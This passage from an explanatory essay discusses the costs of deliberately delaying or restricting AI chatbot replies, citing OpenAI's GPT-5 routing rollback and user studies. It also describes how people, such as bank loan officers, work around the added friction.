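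These losses are small but easy to miss. The lost visitors may have gone to a faster tool or just stopped asking. Visitors to the French site voted on which of two answers was better, so their votes couldn't reflect a delay that slowed both. A bank could miss similar losses if it asked officers only how good the recommendations were.

OpenAI may have lost users over longer waits. When it launched GPT-5 in 2025, ChatGPT began automatically sending some questions to reasoning models, which can take minutes to answer. About four months later, the company ended this automatic routing for people on its free and cheapest plans. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a source who said the routing had reduced the number of daily users. OpenAI said that people on these plans preferred the standard chat. Cost may also have mattered, since the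 share of free users on reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7%. ChatGPT also has an "Answer now" button for people who don't want to wait for the model to finish thinking.

People who keep using a restricted chatbot may find ways around the restriction. One of Chen and Gero's designs showed the chatbot's reply for only 15 seconds at a time. After initial testing, Chen and Gero disabled copying so that people couldn't paste the reply elsewhere and read it there. Another design required prompts of at least 20 words, and they had to add a check for repeated text because people could easily pad their prompts.

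Some of Tan and colleagues' participants avoided waiting by putting more into each request. Twelve people described changing how they used the chatbot because of the delay, and seven of them had 20-second waits. Too few people did this to produce a significant difference in the number of requests.

A loan officer could open five applications in separate tabs, let the delays run at the same time, and then accept all five recommendations. The bank's records would show five full waits, even if she had read nothing. Running the timer only while an application is on screen would prevent this, but she could still look at her phone while she waits. She could also paste the application into a public chatbot that answers immediately, which would expose the customer's data and replace the bank's model with one the bank hasn't tested. Officers may need weeks to discover these tricks and pass them on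 to colleagues, so a one-afternoon trial would probably miss them.
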